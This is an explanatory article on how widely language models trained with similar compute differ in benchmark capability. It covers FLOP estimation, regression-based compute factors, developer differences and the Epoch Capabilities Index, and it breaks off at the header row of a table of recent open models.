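# How much language models trained with similar compute differ in capability

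## What does it mean for models to have similar compute but different capability?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that start out random and that training changes little by little as the program processes a huge body of text. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Models with more training compute generally do better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, but two models with about the same training compute can still score far apart on the same test. The size of that gap affects how well people can judge a model's abilities from its training compute.

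### Training compute

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. Researchers rarely count these operations individually. They use a rule of thumb that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out for the transformer, the design behind most current language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

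The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, takes about twice as much compute, or another four FLOP.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. This calculation leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, includes that work and gets 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference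 of about 6%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. The first model above 10²⁶ in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Because these numbers are so far apart, it is easier to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula should include only these active parameters. Trinity Large, an open model whose compute *UberWeb* (2026) tabulates, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate that figure by a factor of about thirty.

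When a developer doesn't disclose the number of parameters or tokens, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives the example of OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model that took 2,500 chip-days on chips with a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of that speed, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI gives its firmest estimates an error margin of 3x in either direction and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, a margin of 31x, so it is uncertain whether some well-known models used similar compute.

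The usual count also leaves out the compute used for experiments the developer ran and abandoned, and the compute the finished model uses to answer questions. If a larger model wrote some of the training text, the compute used for that larger model normally isn't counted either.

Models with equal compute can differ in design, because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, and developers can trade one for the other. In the *UberWeb* table, SmolLM3-3B (3 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens) and LFM-2.5-1.2B (1.17 billion parameters, 28 trillion tokens) both come to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two older DeepMind models that differ more in size, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 325 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.34 trillion tokens). Their total compute differs by about 3%.

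### Benchmark scores

Capability is harder to define than compute. In practice, researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and guessing earns nothing. Some researchers rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

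A benchmark separates models well only in the middle of its range. If nearly every model fails a test, or nearly every model passes it, models of quite different ability get almost the same score. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many tests of different difficulty into a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But a developer can still prepare a model for particular tests, which can raise its scores on those tests and on the index by more than its general ability improves.

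The score also depends on which stage of the model is tested. The main training on text produces a base model, which is good at continuing a passage but not very good at following a request. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards, such as training on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) or rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model and as a post-trained "Instruct" version.

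Post-training has often added little to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model used about 1% as much compute as its main training, though they cite a post-training share of roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning. Because post-training takes so little compute, many people adapt published base models. In the data that Mertens and colleagues assembled, 770 of the models on one public leaderboard descend from 211 base models. Models with the same base model have nearly identical training compute, even when their scores differ.

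### The line and the cloud

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance improves, on average, as training grows. The first for language models to become widely known came from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on one collection of web pages. Their yardstick was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form:

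L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall, and A and α are positive constants fitted to the data. Kaplan and colleagues used a version without the floor and found an α of about 0.05, provided the developer divides compute well between parameters and tokens. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Graphs of the relation therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply compute by the same factor.

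Benchmark scores are less closely related to compute than loss is. On average, they rise with compute along an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom of the test's range, steep in the middle and flat near the top.

A scaling law of this kind describes one recipe at different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues used the same training text for every model, and when they made the network deeper or wider without changing the number of parameters, the loss changed by only a few percent. This regularity does not hold across recipes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that each family of models has its own constants for each benchmark, and that a prediction from one family is valid only for that family's way of scaling up. A laboratory can therefore find precise curves in its own experiments even though models from many laboratories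 look disordered on one graph.

Mertens and colleagues plotted 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 as dots on a graph, with training compute along the bottom on a logarithmic scale and benchmark score up the side. The dots rise from lower left to upper right, and a line through the middle shows the average score at each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar graph, in which the many adaptations of one base model form a vertical column.

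The cloud's vertical width is the gap in score between the best and worst models trained with the same compute. Its horizontal width is how many times more compute one model needed than another to reach the same score. The slope of the line converts one width into the other. If an average model gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute, a model ten points above the line does as well as an average model with ten times its compute. The horizontal width is more useful for most of what follows, because a ten-point gap means different things on different tests, and plans for future models are stated in terms of compute.

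### Spread, drift and run-to-run variation

Two dots at the same compute can differ in height for several reasons, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The first is the spread among models from the same period. Developers with access to the same published research choose different training texts, architectures and post-training, and some choices work better than others. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) isolated part of this spread at small scale, using sets of 25 models of equal size, each trained on a different collection of text. It defined a benchmark's "signal" as the gap between the best and worst scores in a set, divided by the average score.

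Drift is the movement of the whole cloud over time. As methods and data improve, the average new model needs less compute to reach a given score than the average old one did, so the line shifts to the left. For example, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute. Researchers often express drift as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Estimates of its speed vary widely. The essay's best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Mertens and colleagues found a gain of 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro between early 2023 and late 2024, or three to four times a year. That average may make the gain look steadier than it was, because in their estimates practically all of it came in the first half of the period. Drift also depends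 on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that the score exceeded by only the top 2% of models at a given compute rose steadily over time in mathematics but stayed fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks.

Improvement in methods over time can easily be mistaken for differences between developers. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, a graph that pools two years of releases will show a hundredfold range in the compute used to reach the same capability, even if all developers are equally skilled at any given time. A fair measurement has to compare models released at about the same time or correct for release date. Mertens and colleagues correct for it by fitting a line whose height can differ across three release periods.

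Repeating a training run with the same recipe produces a slightly different model, because training starts from random parameters and usually takes the text in random order. This is called run-to-run variation. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions on how everyday situations continue, the models averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, they averaged 12% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The fifty runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), ten at each of five small model sizes, were also mostly consistent, with a few outliers.

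Variation on this scale cannot explain large gaps between released models, but it can mislead a study of small gaps. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same 3-billion-parameter recipe differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test. The change in method being tested appeared to lower the score slightly in one repetition and raise it in another. Because of the cost, developers almost never repeat their largest runs, so each big model on the graph represents only one of the results its recipe could have produced.

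### Why the width matters

A developer settles the number of parameters and tokens before a large run begins, so its training compute is roughly known before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of basing regulation on compute, and the European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold. How much warning compute can give depends on how much models with similar compute differ in capability. Suppose the average model becomes able to help a novice build a biological weapon at 10²⁷ FLOP. If every model were close to average for its compute, a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be safe in this respect, and a run of 10²⁷ would call for precautions in advance. If instead some models do as well as average ones with ten times their compute, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP could already produce the dangerous ability. The measured differences are large enough to matter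 here, and Mertens and colleagues put one of them at 41 times. Any warning based on compute would then have to apply at much lower compute than the average suggests, and it would cover many models that turn out to be harmless.

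## How is a gap in scores turned into a multiple of compute?

Suppose two models each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an average model with that much compute scores 40% on some test. One model scores 60% and the other 25%. To turn those scores into compute, a researcher needs the fitted line of average scores against compute. The better model's compute factor is how many times 10²⁴ FLOP an average model would need to score 60%. The result depends heavily on the steepness of the line, which is hard to measure.

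### From a score to a compute factor

Percentages are an awkward scale for this purpose. If ten times the compute lifts a model from 40% to 60%, the same increase can't lift another model from 90% to 110%. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, 50% has 0, 60% has 0.41 and 90% has 2.20. The conversion stretches the ends of the range, so the S-shaped curve of scores against compute becomes roughly a straight line.

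They then fit that line by linear regression, which chooses the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible in total:

log-odds = constant + slope × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect raises or lowers the line for every model released in the same period, and the developer effect does the same for every model from the same developer. The residual is what remains for the individual model. In the main fit the slope is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise an average model's score from 40% to about 59%.

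The compute factor follows from asking when an average model with more compute would draw level. Take a model with compute C and residual r, and call its compute factor M. An average model with M × C of compute has the same expected score when

slope × log₁₀(M × C) = slope × log₁₀(C) + r

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the terms containing C cancel. That leaves slope × log₁₀(M) = r, and therefore

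M = 10^(r / slope)

The same formula converts a developer effect or a period effect. What counts as "average" depends on the other terms in the regression. This one includes developer and period effects, so a model's residual measures it against other models from the same developer, after allowing for release period.

The model that scored 60% where 40% was average has a residual of 0.81. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.03, and ten to that power gives a compute factor of about 11, so the model does as well as an average one trained with about 11 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model that scored 25% has a residual of −0.69 and a compute factor of 0.13, so an average model could match it with about an eighth of its compute. The gap between the two models is the ratio of their compute factors, about 81.

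The same calculation, done in reverse, turns a multiple of compute into a gap in scores. Among major developers' models, Mertens and colleagues found a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles of residuals. That is 1.61 orders of magnitude, which multiplied by 0.789 gives a difference of 1.27 in log-odds. This is enough to raise a score from 40% to about 70%, from 5% to 16%, or from 90% to 97%.

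Near the bottom of the range, tiny differences in score can convert to large compute factors. At this slope, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 12% more compute, but going from 1% to 2% corresponds to about eight times the compute. A few lucky answers can therefore greatly change a weak model's compute factor. If a model does no better than guessing, its corrected score is zero or below and has no log-odds.

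### How much the slope matters

The slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so a modest change in the slope can change the factor severalfold. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their regression to major developers alone, and then separately to the lower-compute and higher-compute halves of that group. The table shows the factor each slope gives for the same difference of 1.27 in log-odds.

| Models used to fit the slope | Slope (standard error) | Compute factor for 1.27 in log-odds |
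|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.789 (0.192) | 41 |
| Major developers | 0.885 (0.142) | 27 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 1.096 (0.240) | 14.5 |
| Major developers, larger models | 0.467 (0.116) | about 530 |

The 530-fold figure is a sensitivity test, not a finding that larger models differ by that much. Each of the four regressions has its own residuals, and their spread for the larger models may well be narrower or wider than 1.27. Calculating the actual factor for that group would require both the slope and the residuals from its own regression.

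Even the slope for all models is uncertain. Its standard error of 0.192 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.41 to 1.17. A difference in log-odds of 1.27 would correspond to a compute factor of about 1,200 at the lower end of that interval and 12 at the upper end.

The formula also assumes that better methods shift the line without changing its slope. If a new method made the line steeper, its advantage would grow with scale, and no single compute factor could describe it. Mertens and colleagues checked this by letting the slope differ between their three release periods, and got slopes of 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80. The rise is too small to distinguish from chance in their data, so a constant slope is a reasonable simplification, but the check had little power to detect a real change. The same gap of 1.27 corresponds to 96 times the compute at a slope of 0.64 and 39 times at a slope of 0.80.

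### Errors in the compute figures

Random errors in the compute figures make the fitted line too flat. They shift models left or right on the graph without changing their scores. The models at the far right therefore include some whose compute was overestimated, and these score lower than their position would suggest. The models at the far left include some whose compute was underestimated, and these score higher than their position would suggest.

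In a regression with compute as the only explanatory factor, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true log₁₀ compute across the models, and E is the variance of the errors. If the true figures have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the errors have one of half an order, a factor of about three, then V is 1, E is 0.25, and the fitted slope is 80% of the true one. A gap in scores that is really worth 20 times the compute would appear to be worth about 42 times.

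Errors in the compute estimates also widen the residuals. If a model's compute is understated, its score looks higher than the regression predicts, and the excess is counted as efficiency. The errors therefore increase the numerator of the exponent as well as shrinking its denominator.

A narrow range of compute makes this worse, because V is smaller while E stays the same. If the true standard deviation in the example were half an order of magnitude, the fitted slope would be only half the true one. This may partly explain the flat slope among major developers' larger models, which cover only part of the full compute range and include proprietary systems whose compute is estimated by outsiders. An error shared by all models doesn't change the slope. If every figure were 20% too low, the whole line would move sideways.

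### Developers choose their own compute

The regression could be biased even if the compute figures were perfect, because developers do not choose the size of their training runs at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a laboratory can learn how good its methods are from small experiments and then decide how much to spend on the full run. If the quality of the methods affects that decision, the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

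The bias can make the compute factors too small or too large. Developers with the best methods may also run the largest training runs, because skill and money tend to go together. The regression then attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, so the slope is too steep and the factors are too small. But a developer with much better methods might be able to release the leading model with a modest run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one. Better methods would then go with less compute, so the slope would be too flat and the factors too large.

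Whitfill works this out for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which estimated how quickly better methods reduce the resources needed to reach a given loss. In a simplified version that includes only the amount of training data, the quantity of interest is the yearly improvement divided by the slope. This ratio has the same form as the exponent in the compute factor. Whitfill proves that the bias in the ratio has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and unobserved quality, assuming that datasets grow over time, more data helps, methods improve, and the correlation is not too strongly negative.

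To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and release years from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress was 45% a year in every run, and only the correlation between dataset size and quality changed. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and at 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume, so they are better evidence that the bias can be serious than of its actual size.

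There is also weak evidence from real data. In experiments that vary only the amount of data, the slope for data is about 0.37. The 2024 study, which used models from many developers, found about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the study would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

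The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression give some protection, because they absorb any advantage that a developer has across all its models, but they can't absorb differences between one developer's models. If a laboratory tries several recipes and uses the best one for its largest run, compute and recipe quality are still correlated. Checking the residuals can't reveal this, because the regression always makes them uncorrelated with compute in the data. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or using some outside event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

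### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

Another method, which doesn't require the slope, is to pick a score, list every model that reaches it, and compare their training compute directly. If one model reaches the score with 10²³ FLOP and another needs 10²⁴, the first is ten times as efficient at that score. Researchers mostly use this method to measure change over time, by tracking the least compute any model has used so far to reach the score.

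Taking the minimum is simple, but the result depends on very few models. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing. Among major developers, the compute required fell by a factor of 50 over the period they studied. When they included smaller developers, using the same test and threshold, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method to check their main results. They found yearly reductions in compute ranging from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but considered the method quite unreliable.

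Other data give an even wider range. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages ten benchmarks. Combined with Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025, it implies that the compute needed to score 45 fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, and the compute needed to score 50 by a factor of about 2. Adding models with less certain compute estimates raises that factor of 2 to a seventeen-digit number. Methods could not plausibly improve that fast. The calculation takes a drop between a few models released within weeks of each other and extrapolates it to a full year.

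Errors do not average out as they might in a regression. A model whose compute is greatly underestimated is likely to become the record holder and remain so, while a large overestimate usually has no effect because the model would not have been the minimum anyway. An overestimate does matter for the first model to reach a score, because that model sets the starting point. Grok-3, which used an enormous amount of compute, was the first model with a usable compute estimate to score 45 on the index. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and had used far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The drop in compute between them reflects the two developers' different choices more than a week of technical progress.

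Missing models cause a related problem. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok-3 and would probably have been the first to reach that level, but it was left out of the comparison because there was no good public estimate of its compute.

Averages over many thresholds are steadier than the results for single thresholds. In the same data, a weighted average across scores shows the compute needed to reach a given score falling by a factor of 57 a year. Without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the two models that critics most suspected of distorting the average, the factor drops to 44, while the median stays at 16. This is some reassurance about the general speed of change. But measuring the spread at one moment still requires several models with nearly the same score, released at nearly the same time, and there are rarely enough of them.

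### Putting many tests on one scale

The conversion need not rest on a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of many tests together. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method behind it. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

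A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The log-odds of the score are α × (C − D), which is again a straight line, but with an unknown capability in place of the compute used in the earlier regression.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were not scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. If an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both scored on a hard benchmark, the fit can place all three on the same scale.

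Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two equally difficult tests to show the effect of a benchmark's slope. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. By the same formula, a gap between 40% and 60% corresponds to about 10 points on WeirdML and 4 on ARC-AGI. The index therefore corrects for some of the differences that make raw score gaps hard to compare.

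The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, because shifting or stretching all the capabilities and difficulties together, and adjusting the slopes to match, leaves every predicted score the same. Epoch AI sets both with its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Only differences between models are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

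In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. The original method used the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. The new method is Bayesian and estimates a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark. Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A model's ECI is now the mean of its plausible values, published with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. To enter the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, where tests are most informative.

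The new method still requires some arbitrary choices. Its statistical distribution for scores can't include exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice. A score of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, but 99.99% has 9.2, so the cut-off partly determines how much a perfect score raises a model's ECI.

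The index uses no data on compute. This keeps it independent of any theory about scaling, but it also means that a gap in ECI points has no value in compute until someone supplies a slope. The formula is the same as before, with points in place of log-odds:

compute factor = 10^(gap in points / points gained per tenfold compute)

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues measured the slope of the index against compute within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Fitting one line through all models would be simpler, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope would include the effect of both. Measuring within families removes much of this problem, but the three slopes still differ, from 0.12 to 0.20 on the study's raw scale. The Llama 2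 slope gives an estimate that methods improved about fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 slope gives about twentyfold.

On the published scale, those slopes correspond to 7 to 14 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, depending on the model family and on which of two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used as the anchor. A ten-point gap therefore means roughly 5 to 30 times as much compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-point gain takes less than nine months. The conversion is even rougher for the newest models, because it applies a slope from twelve Llama models of 2023 and 2024 to systems trained with far more compute and by different methods.

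## How wide is the spread among released models?

The spread depends on which models are compared. Mertens and colleagues put the gap between a developer's more and less efficient models at about 41 times the compute, in a sample that includes many small and specialised models. Among nine leading open models from 2025 and early 2026 with nearly equal compute, the gap in scores is equivalent to a roughly 3- to 12-fold difference in compute, without correcting for release date. These nine are more like the models a warning would be about, but the group is small and includes only models that turned out well.

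### The 809 models

Mertens and colleagues took most of their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested more than 4,000 open models under the same conditions until March 2025. The leaderboard had no proprietary models and was missing several of the largest open ones, so they added scores for 87 models from TIGER Labs, which created MMLU-Pro. Some of those scores came from the models' own developers.

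Neither source records how many tokens a model was trained on, so the team collected those numbers by hand from model pages and release papers. For 16 models they fell back on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. They kept these models so that the sample would include important proprietary systems such as GPT-4.5.

They also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and the data did not include the compute this takes. When the team added the ten models back, the main results changed little, except that progress among the top models depended somewhat less on training compute.

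The 211 base models and their adaptations make up most of the remaining entries, with between three and four entries per base model. Each adaptation inherits its base model's token count, plus the tuning tokens where the developer disclosed them. When two versions of one base model score differently, the regression attributes the difference to the developer or to the residual. Much of the residual therefore reflects tuning and specialisation after the stage of training that used the most compute.

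This makes the sample representative of the models published between October 2022 and March 2025, but less representative of what a few well-funded laboratories would get if each spent the same amount on a new flagship model.

### How much of the variation goes with compute

Later models tend to be larger, and some developers train only large ones. Compute, release period and developer are therefore correlated in the data, and there is no single correct way to divide the explained variation in capability among them. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

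Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores (measured in log-odds), the developer 14% and the release period about 7%. The other 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the unexplained share falls to 36%. The team suggests that small developers, many of them non-profit, add idiosyncratic variation.

The shares also depend on the range of compute. When the 122 models are split in half by size, compute varies less within each half, and more of the differences in score are associated with release period or developer. The developer's share reaches 34% in one of the samples.

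The release-period effect is the 7.5-fold gain in shared methods described in the first section. That figure is an average, and the gain varies widely. For the major developers alone, the published coefficients imply a gain of about 2.2 times, which, given its standard error, can't be distinguished from no gain. For their larger models, the same calculation gives about 50 times, mostly because the fitted slope for those models is so flat. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems used as a second test, the gain was 11-fold.

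### Differences between developers

The table converts the published coefficients for developer effects into compute factors, which compare each major developer with the group of small ones. Every major developer is ahead of that group, by a factor that ranges from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The intervals are based on the published standard errors and treat the slope as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

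| Developer | Compute factor relative to small developers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 to 23 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 2 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 62 | 41 to 92 |

The data barely narrow down how efficient OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are. Their intervals run from much less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient. These companies also rarely disclose the size of their models.

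DeepSeek's position at the bottom is surprising for a company known for cheap training. Part of the reason may be that the study overstates DeepSeek-V3's training compute, which makes the model look less efficient than it is. The study uses 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, nearly twenty times Epoch AI's estimate, because of how it counts the model's parameters.

Nvidia's top ranking is fragile too. Nvidia drops to last in the regression that covers only the larger half of the major developers' models, at least 2.0 in log-odds below each of the other nine developers. The company's advantage comes from small models such as Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% on MMLU-Pro with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, whereas Google's earlier Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with 10²³·¹ FLOP. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, and the compute figure leaves out that training.

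A separate set of tests makes Microsoft's result easier to believe. Its Phi-4, released in December 2024, has an ECI of 131.0 in Epoch AI's data of September 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, released five months earlier and trained with slightly more compute, has an ECI of 115.4, and the two models' 90% intervals do not overlap.

Mertens and colleagues checked whether their three broad release periods could have distorted the developer effects, for instance if one company published mostly at the end of a period. They found similar developer factors when they used quarters or a smooth trend over time instead. Developers of smaller models appeared more efficient on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

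### Differences between one developer's models

The 41-fold gap is between the 10th and 90th percentiles of residuals for the major developers' models. A fifth of these models fall outside that range, so the gap between the best and worst is wider.

If the residuals are roughly symmetric, about one model in ten does at least as well as its developer's average model would with six times the compute, and about one in ten does no better than that average model would with a sixth of the compute. A developer's record is therefore only a moderate guide to how capable its next model will be.

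Differences between developers add to this spread. Microsoft's compute factor is about 26 times DeepSeek's. If the 41-fold spread applied equally within both companies, a Microsoft model at the 90th percentile would be around 1,000 times as efficient as a DeepSeek model at the 10th. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain, which makes the 1,000-fold estimate unreliable, but it does show that the full spread among released models is wider than 41-fold.

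On MATH Level 5, the gap within developers is 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers worked specifically on mathematics, which would raise certain models' scores far above what their general ability predicts. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, so work on any one of them affects the total score less.

The abilities that worry regulators, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, are also fairly narrow. If developers can focus on them as they seem to have focused on mathematics, the spread in a dangerous skill may be closer to the 186-fold figure than to the 41-fold one.

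### Why compute can dominate and still predict poorly

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of frontier performance (the highest score any model had reached). This seems hard to reconcile with a 41-fold gap between models from the same company.

Their main example compares the top model of the first release period with the top model of the last. Llama 2 70B, from Meta, scored 30.2% after correction for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, which the regression breaks down as follows:

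| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Difference between Meta and OpenAI | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. The last row shows that GPT-4.5 made poorer use of its compute, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models. The difference of 1.3 in log-odds is equivalent to about a 45-fold difference in compute, so the example that shows compute dominating also contains an individual difference as large as the 41-fold gap. This difference is hard to notice because, by the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which was enough to put it far ahead anyway.

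Compute also separates strong models from weak ones quite well across the whole sample, because the range is so wide. The model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the model at the 5th. An individual model can still be an order of magnitude away from what its compute would predict.

The share of variation that compute explains depends heavily on the range of compute in the sample, as a simplified calculation that leaves out developer and date shows. If the residuals follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles means a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude of compute. Compute would then explain about 70% of the variation in a sample with a 1,321-fold range, but about 17% in a sample spread evenly over a tenfold range. The scatter around the line is the same in both samples, so a high share can simply mean that the sample includes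 models of very different sizes.

The 80 to 90% figure also has weaknesses. In the full sample, compute's share of the top model's score rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of the score itself, so they depend on what counts as zero. The regression measures developers relative to small developers and periods relative to the first period, but compute has no natural starting point on a logarithmic scale. Breaking down the difference in score between two models avoids this problem.

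This result depends on the compute estimates, though. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a tenth of the study's figure, which would make its compute 470 times that of Llama 2 70B. At the same slope, compute would then contribute 2.1 of the 2.5 rise, which is still most of it. Mertens and colleagues ran their own check by removing every model whose size came from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 became the top model, and compute was still the largest contributor. But this check is less reassuring than it seems, because it relies on the same inflated compute figure for DeepSeek-V3.

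To warn of a planned model's abilities, it is more useful to know how far models with similar compute have strayed from the average, especially upwards, than to know the share of variation that compute explains. The compute of a planned run is roughly known, and the weakness of models trained with a thousand times less doesn't help to predict what the new one will be able to do. The frontier result suggests that a new ability will usually appear first in one of the largest runs, so those are the runs to examine most closely.

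### Leading models with nearly equal compute

The study's sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which have since become the most capable models. The ECI covers newer systems. The next table combines compute estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 with ECI values from its data of 1 September 2026. It includes nine models released from May 2025 to January 2026, each trained with between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All are open models that can reason before they answer.

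| Model | Developer | Released | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
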